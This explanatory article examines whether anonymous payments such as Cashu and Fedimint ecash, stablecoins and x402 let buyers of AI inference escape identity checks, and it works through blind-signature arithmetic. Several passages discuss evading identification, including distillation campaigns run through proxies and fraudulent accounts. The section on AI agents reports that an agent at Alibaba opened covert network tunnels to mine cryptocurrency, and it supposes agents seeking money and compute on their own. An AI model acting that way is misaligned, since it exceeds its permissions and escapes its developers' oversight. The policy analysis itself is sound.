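# Anonymous digital payments and know-your-customer controls on AI compute and agents

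## What does it mean to buy AI without being identified?

Artificial intelligence comes on the market in several forms. A buyer can acquire the specialised chips, rent machines that contain them, or pay for answers from a model that another company hosts. All of these are compute, the computing power on which AI runs. Paying for answers means paying for inference, the running of a trained model to get an output. Sellers usually charge for it per request or per token of text. (A token in this sense is a word or a piece of one; in payments the same word means a unit of digital money.)

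People who buy AI inference commonly open an account with an email address and pay by card, which links the purchase to their name. Some sellers accept digital money that works like cash and don't require an account. Governments and AI companies have begun to use identification to decide who can have the most powerful AI and to find out who misused it. Whether cash-like payments defeat these controls depends on what information the payments hide and from whom.

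### Knowing the customer

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking and require a business to establish who its customer is before or while serving them. They are part of the wider anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which also require financial businesses to monitor payments and report suspicious activity. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, writes the international standard, and countries put it into their own law.

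The Financial Action Task Force's recommendations, FATF (2012), revised several times since, set out how banks should check their customers. A bank checks a new customer's identity against independent documents. If the customer is a company, the bank finds out which people own or control it. It asks what the account is for, then monitors transactions to see whether they fit that purpose. A customer who cannot pass these checks gets no account. The bank keeps the identification papers for at least five years after the relationship ends, along with transaction records detailed enough to serve as evidence in a prosecution. It also checks one-off customers when a transaction exceeds a general threshold of 15,000 dollars or euros, or whenever it suspects money laundering.

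Some businesses outside finance have similar duties. FATF's list of them includes casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals, lawyers and company-formation agents, but not sellers of AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes KYC for large cloud providers as a natural extension of its use in finance, and proposes using it to block or flag anonymous users who try to train powerful models. At present, a seller of compute must identify its customers only where a government has made a rule specifically for compute, and any checks it makes elsewhere are voluntary.

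### Card and cash

When someone pays by card, the bank that issued the card knows who they are, because banking rules require it to check. The bank also sees and records the amount, date and recipient of every payment. The seller usually gets a name and billing address too. A supervised intermediary, such as a bank, can also report, stop or reverse a suspicious payment, according to *Anchoring trust in money* (2026), a chapter in the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

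Cash payments involve none of this. The seller doesn't need to know who the buyer is, no intermediary can refuse or reverse the payment, and the only records are those the buyer and seller choose to keep.

Lawyers have long used "bearer" for paper that works in a similar way. AUSTRAC, the Australian financial-crime regulator, defines the bearer of an instrument such as a bearer bond as the person in physical possession of it. In a digital bearer payment, whoever holds the token or secret key can spend it, without a named account. *The technology of retail central bank digital currency* (2020), also from BIS, contrasts account-based and token-based systems. In an account-based system, a database records each sum next to an identity. In a token-based system, the issuer honours a claim from anyone who can prove they know a secret value. Anybody can obtain such a secret, so the system is open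 to all and private by default. The drawbacks are that a user who loses the secret loses the money, and that the police struggle to identify owners or follow flows, much as they do with cash.

"Bearer" describes who can spend the money, however, not who can see the payment. Most cryptocurrencies record each transfer on a public ledger, under addresses instead of names. Stablecoins are tokens on such a ledger that an issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money. BIS calls them "bearer-like" but reports that issuers have in many cases frozen the balance at particular addresses. A holder of stablecoins can therefore spend without giving a name, but the transfer is public and the issuer can freeze the balance. Ecash hides more, because its issuer, the mint, signs digital tokens with a blind signature, which prevents the mint from linking a token's issue to its later spending.

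### Four places where a name can surface

A buyer of AI leaves traces at four points: where they get the money, with the payment issuer, with the seller, and in how they use the service.

Most people get digital money by exchanging ordinary money for it at an on-ramp, such as a cryptocurrency exchange, and change it back at an off-ramp. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, explain that regulators concentrate on these points because a decentralised ledger has no bank in the middle that a government could instruct, whereas an exchange is a business that can be made subject to KYC rules. An exchange that has seen a customer's passport can connect that person to the coins they withdrew. This control has gaps, because some exchanges enforce KYC poorly or operate in countries without such rules, and a person who earns tokens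 instead of buying them need not use an on-ramp.

What an issuer can see of a payment depends on the instrument. A bank sees the payer, payee and amount, while the company behind a stablecoin sees addresses and amounts. An ecash mint sees that somebody bought ecash and that some seller later redeemed some, but it cannot link the purchase to the redemption.

A seller may ask customers to identify themselves however they pay. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, for "a few use cases" the company asks users for a physical government-issued photo ID, and possibly a live selfie, to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and comply with the law. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a similar check for businesses and individuals who want to use certain models or features. A person can verify only one account or organisation, and a customer who fails keeps whatever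 access they already had. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme has stricter entry requirements. According to *Trusted access for cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, individuals must verify their identity, hold a paid plan and register a physical security key.

Discussions of payment easily overlook that using a service can also identify the buyer. In *Private Again*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a reader who wants a book on a stigmatised subject. Ordinarily, the search is linked to an account, the order to a name, the card to a bank and the parcel to a home. An AI agent could buy the book through its own account, using a single-use card and a parcel locker, so that the shop would never learn who the reader was. Mukherjee and Chang concede that device fingerprints, payment metadata or links between sessions might defeat this arrangement. AI inference is easier to buy anonymously than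 a book because it needs no delivery address, but harder because the customer must keep sending the seller text.

A customer's prompts and the technical data sent with them can reveal a lot about who the customer is. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes three campaigns of distillation, the extraction of one model's abilities by collecting its outputs in bulk. The operators used proxy services and fraudulent accounts, so the names on the accounts would not have helped identify them. Anthropic noticed prompts whose volume, structure and focus differed from normal use, and attributed each campaign to a specific laboratory with high confidence, in part by correlating IP addresses, the numbers that locate a machine on the internet.

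Buyers whose connection doesn't identify them can still be identified by what they write. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system in which language models extract identifying details from a pseudonymous person's writing, search for candidates, and reason over the best matches. With internet access, it re-identified users of the forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic's interview study with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours. They did not test it on customers' prompts. A long run of personal questions to a chatbot is similar enough to the material they tested to suggest that the system would often work on it, but a few terse programming requests would provide much less identifying detail.

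An anonymous payment therefore protects the buyer well at one of the four points, the issuer. It protects the buyer partly at another, because the seller doesn't learn what a card would have revealed. It doesn't remove the on-ramp's records, stop the seller from demanding a passport, or hide the contents of the prompts.

### One purchase, paid two ways

Suppose that a woman wants ten dollars' worth of answers about an illness she has told nobody about.

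If a customer pays an AI company by card, the money comes from a bank account that she opened with her passport. Her bank records the company's name, the date and the amount. The bank can decline the payment, and she can dispute it later if the service never works. The AI company has her name, email address and billing address. Each question she sends carries her account credentials, so the company can link all her questions to each other and to her name. *ZK API Usage Credits*, a proposal from the Ethereum blockchain's research forum, identifies this linkage as the privacy drawback of logging in by email or paying by card. An investigator who starts with a single troubling prompt can find her by requesting records from the AI company and her bank.

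She could instead pay with ecash. She buys bitcoin at an exchange, which checks her identity and knows that the coins left, and trades it for tokens at a mint. *Routstr*, a post from the developers of the ecash system Cashu, describes the kind of market where she could spend them. Her software sends a token with the request and gets an answer back, with no sign-up, card or KYC. When the seller redeems the token, the mint checks that nobody has spent it before and pays out, but can't tell that it was hers. If the seller takes the token and returns a useless answer, she can't dispute the payment through a bank.

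The exchange knows that the buyer acquired bitcoin, but not what happened to it afterward. The seller knows what someone asked about the illness and, unless she hid it, the network address the question came from. Nobody holds a record that links the two. In Foresight Institute's *Routstr*, the market's builders promise that buyers "stay anonymous". That is a fair description of the payment but too strong for the purchase as a whole, since she may have mentioned her town, age and doctor in the first question.

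### Three buyers

A private person who wants confidentiality is one of three kinds of buyer that the debate tends to confuse, and the easiest to defend. They usually want nothing that a seller would refuse them, and they could pass an identity check, but they would rather not have their questions filed under their name. *The technology of retail central bank digital currency* gives a reason for sympathy that is unrelated to AI: when merchants can link payments to customer profiles, customers hand over data along with their money. Mukherjee and Chang add that a seller who cannot tell who is buying cannot charge some groups more than others, though buyers whom the seller harms in another way will also have trouble proving it.

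A person intent on misuse wants the same token for a different reason. They expect a seller to refuse them, ban them afterwards, or give their name to the police. Anonymous money may help, but false accounts can serve the same end, as the distillation campaigns showed for a well-resourced customer. The motives also overlap. Routstr's developers object both to the link between usage and identity and to companies' power to cut customers off or decide what they may ask. The private patient cares mostly about the link, but a banned fraudster would pay to escape the same power to cut customers off.

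The remaining buyer is an AI agent, software built on a model that takes actions, including purchases, over many steps. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, reports that agents already make blockchain payments without a human approving each one, mostly within preset spending limits. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agents' commerce, points out that KYC and AML rules assume a human account holder, and asks who the "customer" is when the agent controls the wallet. For most agents, the customer is the known person or company the agent acts for. Wu holds the company that deploys an agent responsible for it, and *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that every firm dealing with an agent ask which legal person is ultimately behind it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further and proposes that agents present registered credentials when they transact, with no new burden on humans who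 buy for themselves. That requires sellers to distinguish agents from humans, which they can't do from a bearer token alone.

The hard cases are agents whose developers are anonymous, which Wu calls unresolved, and agents that act for no one. Marino and Juels argue that nearly any goal is easier to reach with money, so an agent whose aims have drifted from its owner's may seek money unprompted and could spend it on compute from suppliers who don't know they are selling to an AI. They cite an agent under development at Alibaba that surprised its developers by opening covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency. This is evidence that an agent may seek money without instructions, but that agent didn't buy compute, and Marino and Juels acknowledge that on-ramps, freezable stablecoins and public ledgers reduce the danger. Still, unlike the other two buyers, an agent acting on its own has no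 passport and no face to photograph. It could buy from a seller who requires only a token, but an identity check that merely annoys a patient would stop it unless it could borrow or fake a human's papers.

### The claim

The worry about all three is the same, that bearer payments let buyers obtain AI that identification rules would otherwise have denied them or traced to them. Either half of this claim could be false even if the other is true.

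Bearer payments can defeat a denial only if some rule or seller would have turned the buyer away and another seller offers something comparably capable for bearer tokens. Much ordinary access involves no check, so there is no denial to defeat. Buyers can also get past a refusal without anonymous money. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer rejected by one provider can split the work among several others or move to another country, and an ordinary card may be enough for that.

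Bearer payments such as ecash prevent tracing only if an investigator would have needed the card record to identify the buyer. If an IP address or the prompts themselves reveal who the buyer is, paying in ecash is extra trouble and hides very little. But when those leads fail, the missing payment record may be the only thing that prevents identification.

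## How does ecash hide the payer?

The cryptographer David Chaum presented the idea behind ecash in 1982, when electronic banking was beginning to spread. In *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983), he expected the design of the new payment systems to affect both personal privacy and the criminal use of payments. He wanted a system that dealt with both, although the two seem to conflict.

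In *Achieving Electronic Privacy*, a 1992 article for *Scientific American*, Chaum starts with a simpler scheme that has no privacy. A customer, Alice, has her computer choose a random 100-digit number. Her bank signs the number with a key reserved for one-dollar notes and takes a dollar from her account. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. Alice gives the signed number to a shop, which sends it to the bank. The bank checks its signature to rule out forgery, checks that the number has not been spent before, and credits the shop. Because the bank sees the number both when Alice withdraws it and when the shop deposits it, the bank can list everywhere she spends her notes.

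With a blind signature, the bank signs the number without seeing it. In *Blind signature systems*, his patent on the method, Chaum compares this to signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. Alice puts a blank slip inside, the bank signs the outside, and the carbon copies the signature onto the slip. If the bank signs two of these envelopes and Alice later shows it the two slips, it can recognise its signature on both but can't tell which slip was in which envelope.

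### The arithmetic of a blind signature

Chaum's patent uses RSA, a signature system based on remainders. All calculations use a public number n, and only the remainder after dividing by n is kept at each multiplication. In a small example, n is 33, the public exponent is 3, and the private exponent, which only the mint knows, is 7. Raising a number to one of these powers and then the other gives back the original number. The mint signs a message by raising it to the power 7, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it and comparing the result with the message.

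Suppose that Alice wants a signature on the message 5, which will be the serial number of her token.

1. She picks a secret random number, the blinding factor, in this case 2. She cubes it to get 8 and multiplies her message by the result. 5 × 8 = 40, which leaves 7, so she sends the mint 7.
2. The mint charges her and signs what it received. 7 to the power 7 is 823,543, which leaves 28. The mint sends her 28.
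3. Alice divides by her blinding factor and gets 14. (If the division didn't come out even, she would multiply by 17 instead, because 2 × 17 leaves 1.)
4. Anyone can now check the token. 14 cubed is 2,744, which leaves 5, the original message.

This works because the mint raised both parts of the product to the power 7. Raising the message to that power produced the signature Alice wanted. She had already raised the blinding factor to the public exponent, 3, so the mint's private exponent, 7, reversed that and left 2, which she could divide out. She ends up with the same signature the mint would have produced if she had shown it the 5.

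When somebody spends the token, the mint sees the numbers 5 and 14 for the first time. It can't match them to the 7 it signed, because other messages could also have produced a 7. For example, the message 2 with a blinding factor of 26 gives 7, since 26 cubed leaves 20 when divided by 33, and 2 × 20 leaves 7. Every message that has no factor in common with 33 has its own blinding factor that leads to 7, and if Alice chose hers at random, all of these messages are equally likely.

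More computing power would not help the mint, because the 7 contains nothing for it to discover. Chaum calls such notes "unconditionally untraceable" and points out that even if the shop and the bank pooled their records, they could not find out who spent which note. A forger with enough computing power could break the signature, but the payer's anonymity depends only on how unpredictable her random numbers are.

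### Why real systems use hashes and large keys

The small example would not work as money because anyone could forge tokens. A forger can pick a signature first, say 4, and cube it to get 64, which leaves 31 when divided by 33. The message 31 with the signature 4 then passes the check, though the mint never signed it. Someone with two genuine tokens can also make a third by multiplying the messages and multiplying the signatures. The signature on 5 is 14 and the signature on 2 is 29. The product of the signatures is 406, which leaves 10 when divided by 33, and 10 is a valid signature on the message 5 × 2 = 10.

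Real systems prevent this by signing a hash of the message, the output of a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990) describes a coin that consists of a random number and the bank's signature on the number's hash. A forger can still work backwards from a made-up signature to a hash, but has no practical way to find a number that produces that hash.

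The key has to be large because anyone who can factor n can work out the private exponent. For example, if n is 33, its factors are 3 and 11. Subtracting 1 from each factor and multiplying the results gives 20. If the public exponent is 3, the private exponent is 7, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. *RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood, 2023), a specification for software developers, gives test keys of 4,096 bits, or more than 1,200 digits. It cites a proof that, under standard assumptions, a client who obtains some number of signatures cannot turn them into even one more. It also warns that a quantum computer could factor such keys. Its owner could then forge tokens, but could not use it to identify who spent old ones, because the blinding doesn't rely on factoring being hard.

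### Cashu's version

Chaum's company DigiCash fitted copiers and coffee machines in two Amsterdam office buildings to accept digital notes. The patent later passed to other owners and has expired. Developers have since revived the idea using Bitcoin. *Proof of reserves and non-double spends for Chaumian Mints* (2023) describes Cashu, open-source software by a pseudonymous developer called Callebtc. A Cashu mint holds bitcoin in the Lightning network, a system for fast bitcoin payments, and issues tokens backed by that bitcoin. Amounts are usually in sats, each a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin.

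Cashu replaces RSA with elliptic-curve arithmetic, which uses points on a curve in place of ordinary numbers. Adding two points gives a third, and adding a point to itself repeatedly multiplies it by a whole number. Multiplying is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the multiplier from the result. *NUT-00*, the first part of Cashu's specification, sets out the scheme using the same curve that Bitcoin uses for signatures. Capital letters stand for points and lowercase letters for numbers, except for the secret x, which is a string of text.

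Everyone knows a starting point, G. The mint picks a private key k and publishes the public key K = kG. To get a token, Alice's wallet picks a random secret x and turns it into a point:

Y = hash_to_curve(x)

It then picks a random blinding factor r, adds rG to hide Y, and sends the mint the result:

B′ = Y + rG

The mint multiplies what it received by its private key and returns

C′ = kB′

This equals kY + krG. Alice can't compute k, but she knows r and the public key K, and rK is the same point as krG. She subtracts it:

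C = C′ − rK = kY

The token is the pair (x, C). When somebody hands it in, the mint computes hash_to_curve(x), multiplies the result by k and checks that the product equals C.

Ordinary numbers can replace the points to show the algebra, though they provide no security. Let G = 1 and k = 4, so that K = 4, and let Y = 9 and r = 5. Alice sends 9 + 5 = 14. The mint returns 4 × 14 = 56. She subtracts 5 × 4 = 20 to get 36, which is 4 × 9. As with RSA, the mint can't learn anything about Y from B′, because any other point could have led to the same B′ with a different r. Somsen writes in *Blind Diffie-Hellman Key Exchange (blind ecash)* that the mint recognises the returned value as its own but can't distinguish it from others it signed.

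The hash function also prevents forgery. If Alice could choose Y freely, she could choose Y = 3G, compute kY as 3K from the public key K, and forge as many tokens as she liked. A hash yields a point whose multiplier nobody knows, so only the mint can calculate kY. In practice, the software hashes the secret together with a counter and increases the counter until the output corresponds to a point on the curve.

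With an RSA token, a shop can check the signature on its own. Checking a basic Cashu token requires the private key, so only the mint can do it. Cashu's token format can include an optional proof that lets the recipient check the signature without contacting the mint.

### Fixed amounts

A mint that signs blindly can't see what it is signing, so Alice could try to write "one million" in a message and pay for only one. Ecash prevents this by making a token's value depend on the key that signs it, not on the message. Cashu's *NUT-02* describes a keyset, a group of keys with one for each amount (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). A token signed with the mint's 8-sat key is worth 8 sats, and a wallet can hold 13 sats as tokens of 8, 4 and 1.

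The fixed amounts also protect privacy. If the mint issued a token for exactly 13,371 sats, it could easily recognise that token later, but an 8-sat token looks like every other 8-sat token. According to a design note from Taler, another ecash system, too many denominations reduce anonymity, while too few are inefficient.

### Stopping a token from being spent twice

A token is a piece of data, so Alice can copy it and try to pay two people with it. The mint therefore keeps a list of the secrets it has already accepted and refuses any token whose secret is on it. The list doesn't endanger Alice's privacy, because the mint never saw the secret when it signed the token. To keep the list from growing forever, a mint can give a keyset an expiry date, after which it no longer has to honour tokens signed with that keyset and can delete their records.

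Carol, the recipient, can't see the mint's list of spent secrets, so she can't tell whether Alice has already spent the token elsewhere. She therefore swaps it at once. Her wallet sends the token to the mint with new blinded messages for the same total. The mint checks the token, adds its secret to the list, and signs the new messages. Carol now has tokens whose secrets only she knows.

Cashu's *NUT-03* gives an example in which Alice has 64 sats, in tokens of 32, 16 and 16, and owes Carol 40. She can't make 40 from those, so she swaps them with the mint for tokens of 32, 16, 8 and 8. She sends Carol the 32 and one of the 8s, and Carol swaps them for tokens of her own. The payment isn't final until Carol's swap succeeds, because Alice could spend her copy of the tokens first.

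Mints may charge a fee for each token they take in. In Cashu's example, the fee is a tenth of a sat per token, with the total rounded up to a whole sat, so handing in one to ten tokens costs 1 sat. That is trivial for a purchase of several thousand sats but substantial for a single request that costs 3 sats.

Chaum and colleagues designed a way to make payments without contacting the bank each time. Alice puts her account number into each coin as two halves, each of which looks random by itself. If the account number is 1011 and she picks a random mask of 0110, the other half is 1101, which has a 1 wherever the first two differ. Each coin contains many such pairs, made with different masks. The bank has her prepare twice as many blinded candidates as necessary, opens a random half to check that she isn't cheating, and then signs the rest.

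When she pays, the shop sends a random string of bits, and each bit determines which half of a pair in the coin she reveals. One payment reveals nothing about her. If she spends the coin again, the second shop's string will almost certainly differ from the first in at least one bit, so the bank will get both halves of some pair and combine them into her account number. The bank can then punish double-spenders while honest payers stay anonymous, but only because it already knows who its account holders are. Cashu has no accounts, so its mints can't punish double-spenders afterward and have to check each token before the recipient can rely on it.

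### What the mint sees

A Cashu mint deals with its users at three moments: when it issues tokens for an incoming Lightning payment, when it swaps old tokens for new ones, and when it redeems tokens by making a Lightning payment for the holder.

| Step | What the mint sees | What the tokens do not reveal to it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The incoming payment, the amounts and the blinded messages | The secrets it is signing |
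| Swap | The old tokens' secrets and amounts, and new blinded messages | Who first received the old tokens, and the secrets in the new ones |
| Redemption | The tokens' secrets and amounts, and the payment it must make | Who first received the tokens |

In each swap, the mint sees which old tokens were submitted with which new blinded messages. But it won't recognise the new tokens when they return, so it can't trace tokens from one swap to the next. It also can't be sure whether a swap was a payment or just a user making change.

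Cashu's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* acknowledge that redeeming ecash exposes more than issuing it. Lightning hides the sender of a payment fairly well, but a mint paying for a user can almost certainly identify the recipient. The mint may therefore learn that one of its users paid a particular AI company, without learning which user. If the company accepts ecash directly, the mint sees only a swap, unless it recognises the company in some other way.

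Ecash protects the payer better than the recipient. Alice knows the secrets in the tokens she gave Carol. If she gives those secrets to the mint, it can find out when Carol swapped the tokens and perhaps Carol's network address. Chaum presents this as a benefit, since a customer can choose to reveal her numbers and have her notes stopped or traced. An investigator could use the same method to learn about a suspicious seller by buying something from them. But the investigator can't trace a buyer from tokens that a seller hands over, because the mint never connected the secrets in those tokens to anyone.

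### What weakens the anonymity

Blinding hides a payment among all the tokens of the same amount that the mint signed with the same key. The more of these tokens there are, the harder it is for the mint to work out when it issued the one being spent. If there is only one, the mint can tell exactly when it issued it, however good the cryptography. Cashu's developers warn that this is more likely with larger amounts. Many people may hold 8-sat tokens at a given moment, but perhaps only one person holds a token for 1,048,576 sats, about a hundredth of a bitcoin.

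A payer also has no good way to find out how many other users they are hidden among. Cashu's developers say that even a mint's operator can't determine how many users it has, because there are no accounts. The operator can count the tokens it has signed, but a thousand tokens might belong to a thousand people or to one program. Users of different mints don't help hide one another, because each mint issues its own tokens and redeems only those.

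Using many small tokens doesn't entirely solve the problem of large amounts, because handing them in together reveals that they belong together, and their total may be distinctive. If one person buys 13,371 sats' worth of tokens and somebody redeems 13,371 sats an hour later, the mint can guess that the two are connected, though it can't prove it from the tokens. Rythm's *Open Protocols*, a software project's blog, also warns about redeeming a similar amount soon after buying. A buyer who gets tokens only when needed and spends them immediately, as a program paying for its next request might, is easier to link this way than someone who keeps a balance for weeks.

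The order in which a wallet requests tokens can also reveal the size of a payment. If a wallet requests tokens of 16, 8, 2, 64 and 8 sats, the mint might suspect that the first three make up a payment of 26 and the rest is change. Cashu's specification therefore has wallets sort their requests from smallest to largest, although its example of the 40-sat payment doesn't follow this rule. It also recommends one standard format for the secrets. Otherwise, a mint might notice secrets of an unusual length and conclude that they came from the same wallet software.

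The protocol does not hide a wallet's network address from the mint. If the mint logs the same address when it issues tokens and when it redeems them, it can link the two events without breaking the cryptography. Cashu's developers leave this to separate tools that conceal network traffic. They also note that people send each other tokens outside the protocol, such as in chat messages, and records of those messages can identify both sender and recipient.

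Cashu lets users lock a token so that only the holder of a particular key can spend it, which protects the token from theft while it is being sent. But locking creates a new way to identify people, because someone who receives many tokens locked to the same key shows the mint that key each time they spend one. Under Cashu's *NUT-28*, the sender disguises the recipient's key differently for each payment, so the recipient can still spend the tokens but the mint can't link the payments.

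This privacy assumes that the mint follows the protocol and merely keeps records. A dishonest mint could give one customer a private key used for nobody else. It could then recognise that customer's tokens despite the blinding, because only they would pass the check under that key. To guard against this, wallets calculate an identifier from the mint's public keys and check that the mint is using the expected keyset. This helps only if other users see the same keys. Ordinary key changes can also shrink the group of possible payers, because each token carries its keyset's identifier. Someone who returns after a long absence with tokens from a retired keyset may be one of very few people still holding them.

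Dishonest wallet software could do more damage than a dishonest mint. Denis and colleagues point out that the software could hide information, such as the user's network address, in numbers that are supposed to be random.

### The mint has the money

In exchange for this privacy, users have to trust the mint with their money. Cashu's developers describe a token as an IOU for bitcoin that the mint holds. If the operator takes the bitcoin and disappears, the tokens are worthless. Users can also lose money if the software has a bug or the browser storage that contains their tokens is wiped. The developers advise people not to put in any money they aren't willing to lose.

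A mint can also issue more tokens than it has bitcoin to cover. A Cashu mint has no account balances that an auditor could total and compare with its reserves, as a bank's auditor can, and users can't see how many tokens it has signed. If the mint signs tokens worth an extra million sats for itself, they look like all the others, and the shortfall may go unnoticed until too many people ask for their bitcoin at once.

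*Proof of reserves and non-double spends for Chaumian Mints* proposes a way for mints to prove their bitcoin reserves, and describes Callebtc's matching proposal for proving how much they owe. In Callebtc's scheme, a mint regularly replaces its secret keys, then publishes the old keys and the blind signatures it made with them so that outsiders can check its records. The mint has to retire a key before publishing it, because anyone could use an active key to forge tokens. Even a complete set of proofs would show only that the mint had the money when it made them, and the operator could still take the money afterward.

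A larger mint gives payers more privacy by hiding each one among more users. It is also less safe, because its operator has more to steal and it is a more obvious target for the police. A contributor to *DNM, eCash and privacy*, a discussion on a forum for Bitcoin developers, argues that a central mint for illegal markets would be a single point of failure, and that if the authorities forced it to close, its users couldn't recover any of their funds. The operators could stay anonymous to protect themselves, but then most users wouldn't know who had their money.

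Ecash is much better suited to buying answers from a model than to paying for a large training run. Someone who keeps ten dollars at a mint to pay for AI inference can tolerate the risk of losing it, and small tokens also hide the payer among the most users. Someone who wants to spend a hundred thousand dollars on rented machines would have to entrust that sum to an operator against whom they had no easily enforceable claim, and would stand out among the mint's other users.

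### Sharing the key among guardians

Fedimint, another open-source ecash system built on Bitcoin, reduces the need to trust one operator. A federation of people called guardians runs the mint. Each guardian has a share of the signing key, and a token is valid only if enough of them help sign it. They control the bitcoin in a similar way.

The small numbers from the Cashu example can show how people sign with a key that none of them has. Suppose the key is 4 and any two of three guardians should be able to sign. Whoever sets up the shares picks a secret number, say 3, and adds it to the key once for the first guardian, twice for the second and three times for the third, which gives shares of 7, 10 and 13. One share doesn't reveal the key, because the secret number could have been anything. But doubling the first share and subtracting the second gives the key, 14 − 10 = 4.

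Doing this calculation on the shares would expose the key, but the guardians never need to do it. Alice sends her blinded message, 14, to the first two guardians, who multiply it by their shares and return 98 and 140. She doubles the first answer and subtracts the second to get 56, the number a single mint with the key 4 would have sent her. She then removes the blinding as before. A real federation uses much larger numbers and sets up the shares so that nobody ever knows the whole key.

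With this arrangement, one guardian can't steal the money or issue tokens alone, and the mint can keep working if a guardian's computer fails. Blinding still hides who paid whom. According to Fedimint's *Privacy and Trust*, guardians can't see a user's balance or link the person who received a note to the person who redeemed it. But they do process the notes, so a user can still be identified if there are too few other users or the amount is unusual, as at a single mint.

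Fedimint's developers acknowledge that a majority of guardians could collude to steal the bitcoin, or issue more notes than they have bitcoin to back. Users who pay someone outside the federation over Lightning also have to trust a gateway, which takes their ecash and makes the payment. Sharing the key is safer than relying on one operator if the guardians are independent, because several of them would have to collude, but it adds no protection if they are all one person using several names.

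For this reason, the developers advise people to join federations run by family, close friends or respected members of their community, whose relationships or reputation would suffer if they stole. This makes the money safer but can weaken anonymity. In a federation of eight relatives, the guardians may be able to work out who is buying AI services in a few guesses. The developers suggest belonging to more than one federation, keeping savings in a small one run by family and everyday spending money in a larger one, where there are more people to hide among.

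## How do stablecoins, Lightning and prepaid cards compare with ecash?

Ecash, stablecoins, Lightning and prepaid cards can all be used to pay without a named account. They differ in who can see a payment, who can stop it, and whether the fee is too high for a one-cent purchase. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most widely deployed standard for payments by AI agents is x402, which lets software pay for a web request with a stablecoin.

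### How x402 works

The web's designers reserved reply code 402 for "Payment Required", but the IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), a draft internet standard, notes that nobody standardised it for common use. Visa attributes this to fixed card fees, which made payments under a dollar uneconomic. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402, which uses the code for payments.

Suppose that an agent wants one answer from a hosted model, at a price of one cent.

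1. The agent sends its request to the seller's server, with no account or password.
2. The server replies with the code 402, a price, the token it accepts, the blockchain to use and the address to pay. In an example from the x402 specification, the price is 10,000 units of USDC, a stablecoin issued by the company Circle. A dollar contains a million of these units, so the price is one cent. The agent has 60 seconds to pay.
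3. The agent signs an authorisation. This contains its own address, the seller's address, the amount, a short period of validity and a random number that works only once. The agent then repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks and broadcasts payments. The facilitator verifies the signature, the agent's balance, the amount and the time, and simulates the transfer to make sure it will succeed. It then sends the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee. The program that governs USDC moves the cent to the seller's address.
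5. The server delivers the answer with a receipt that identifies the transaction.

The facilitator never holds the money, according to Cloudflare's *x402* documentation. The facilitator also can't redirect a payment, because the agent's signature covers the recipient and the amount. But nothing guarantees that payment and delivery happen together. Airre and Lijour point out in *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents* that settlement lags the request and that sending each request twice adds delay.

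Coinbase runs a facilitator that settles a seller's first 1,000 blockchain transactions each month for free and charges a tenth of a cent for each one after that, which is 10 per cent of a one-cent sale. Sellers can reduce the cost by collecting signed vouchers and claiming thousands of them in one transaction.

A facilitator can also check payments for signs of crime. Coinbase's facilitator declines payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses, and Airre and Lijour consider facilitators a natural place for such controls. However, the facilitator screens addresses, not people, so it has little information to assess a new address. Galaxy Research, part of a cryptocurrency investment firm, adds that an agent with its own wallet can submit a payment without any facilitator.

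The x402 standard specifies the messages but not which money to use. A seller can enter the code for an ordinary currency in place of a token, and OSS Korea's *x402 Open Payments. Open Governance* (2026), a set of conference slides, lists cards as one way to settle. In practice, almost everyone uses the stablecoin USDC. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, traced 52.68 million dollars through known facilitators and found that 99.6 per cent of it was in USDC. One reason may be that early versions of x402 relied, according to Airre and Lijour, on a signed-transfer feature that USDC had and its rivals USDT and DAI lacked. Hodge's figure covers three public blockchains, so it would not include any Lightning or ecash payments.

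### Stablecoins leave a public trail

FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) explains that stablecoin issuers check the customers who buy from them directly, typically exchanges and institutions. People who get the tokens later may face no checks if they keep their own secret keys, which are all they need to spend the tokens. When two such people pay each other, FATF's standards generally impose no AML duties, because those duties fall on intermediaries.

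The payments are nonetheless public. Suppose the woman with questions about her illness buys $10 of USDC at an exchange, moves it to her own wallet and spends it on a thousand one-cent answers. If the seller settles each payment separately, the blockchain records a thousand transfers from her address to the seller's, and the time of each. Anyone can read these records, and Dune, a data company, publishes a dataset of x402 payments that lists payers, recipients and facilitators. The blockchain doesn't contain her name or her questions. But an investigator who knows the seller's address can trace the payments back to the exchange and ask who she is, whereas with ecash the investigator could trace them only as far as the mint.

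The trail is less useful if it never reaches a business that knows who the customer is. Hodge notes that people can declare in public registries that they own an agent's address, but most don't, and nobody verifies the claims. Settling in batches also hides individual requests from outsiders, although they can still see money enter and leave the arrangement.

### Freezing an address

A stablecoin's issuer usually controls the program that moves the tokens and can use it to block transfers from a particular address. Circle's terms reserve this right for USDC, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), a study of emergency powers on blockchains. Tether, which issues USDT, carried out its largest freeze in January 2026, when it blocked 182 million dollars in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company.

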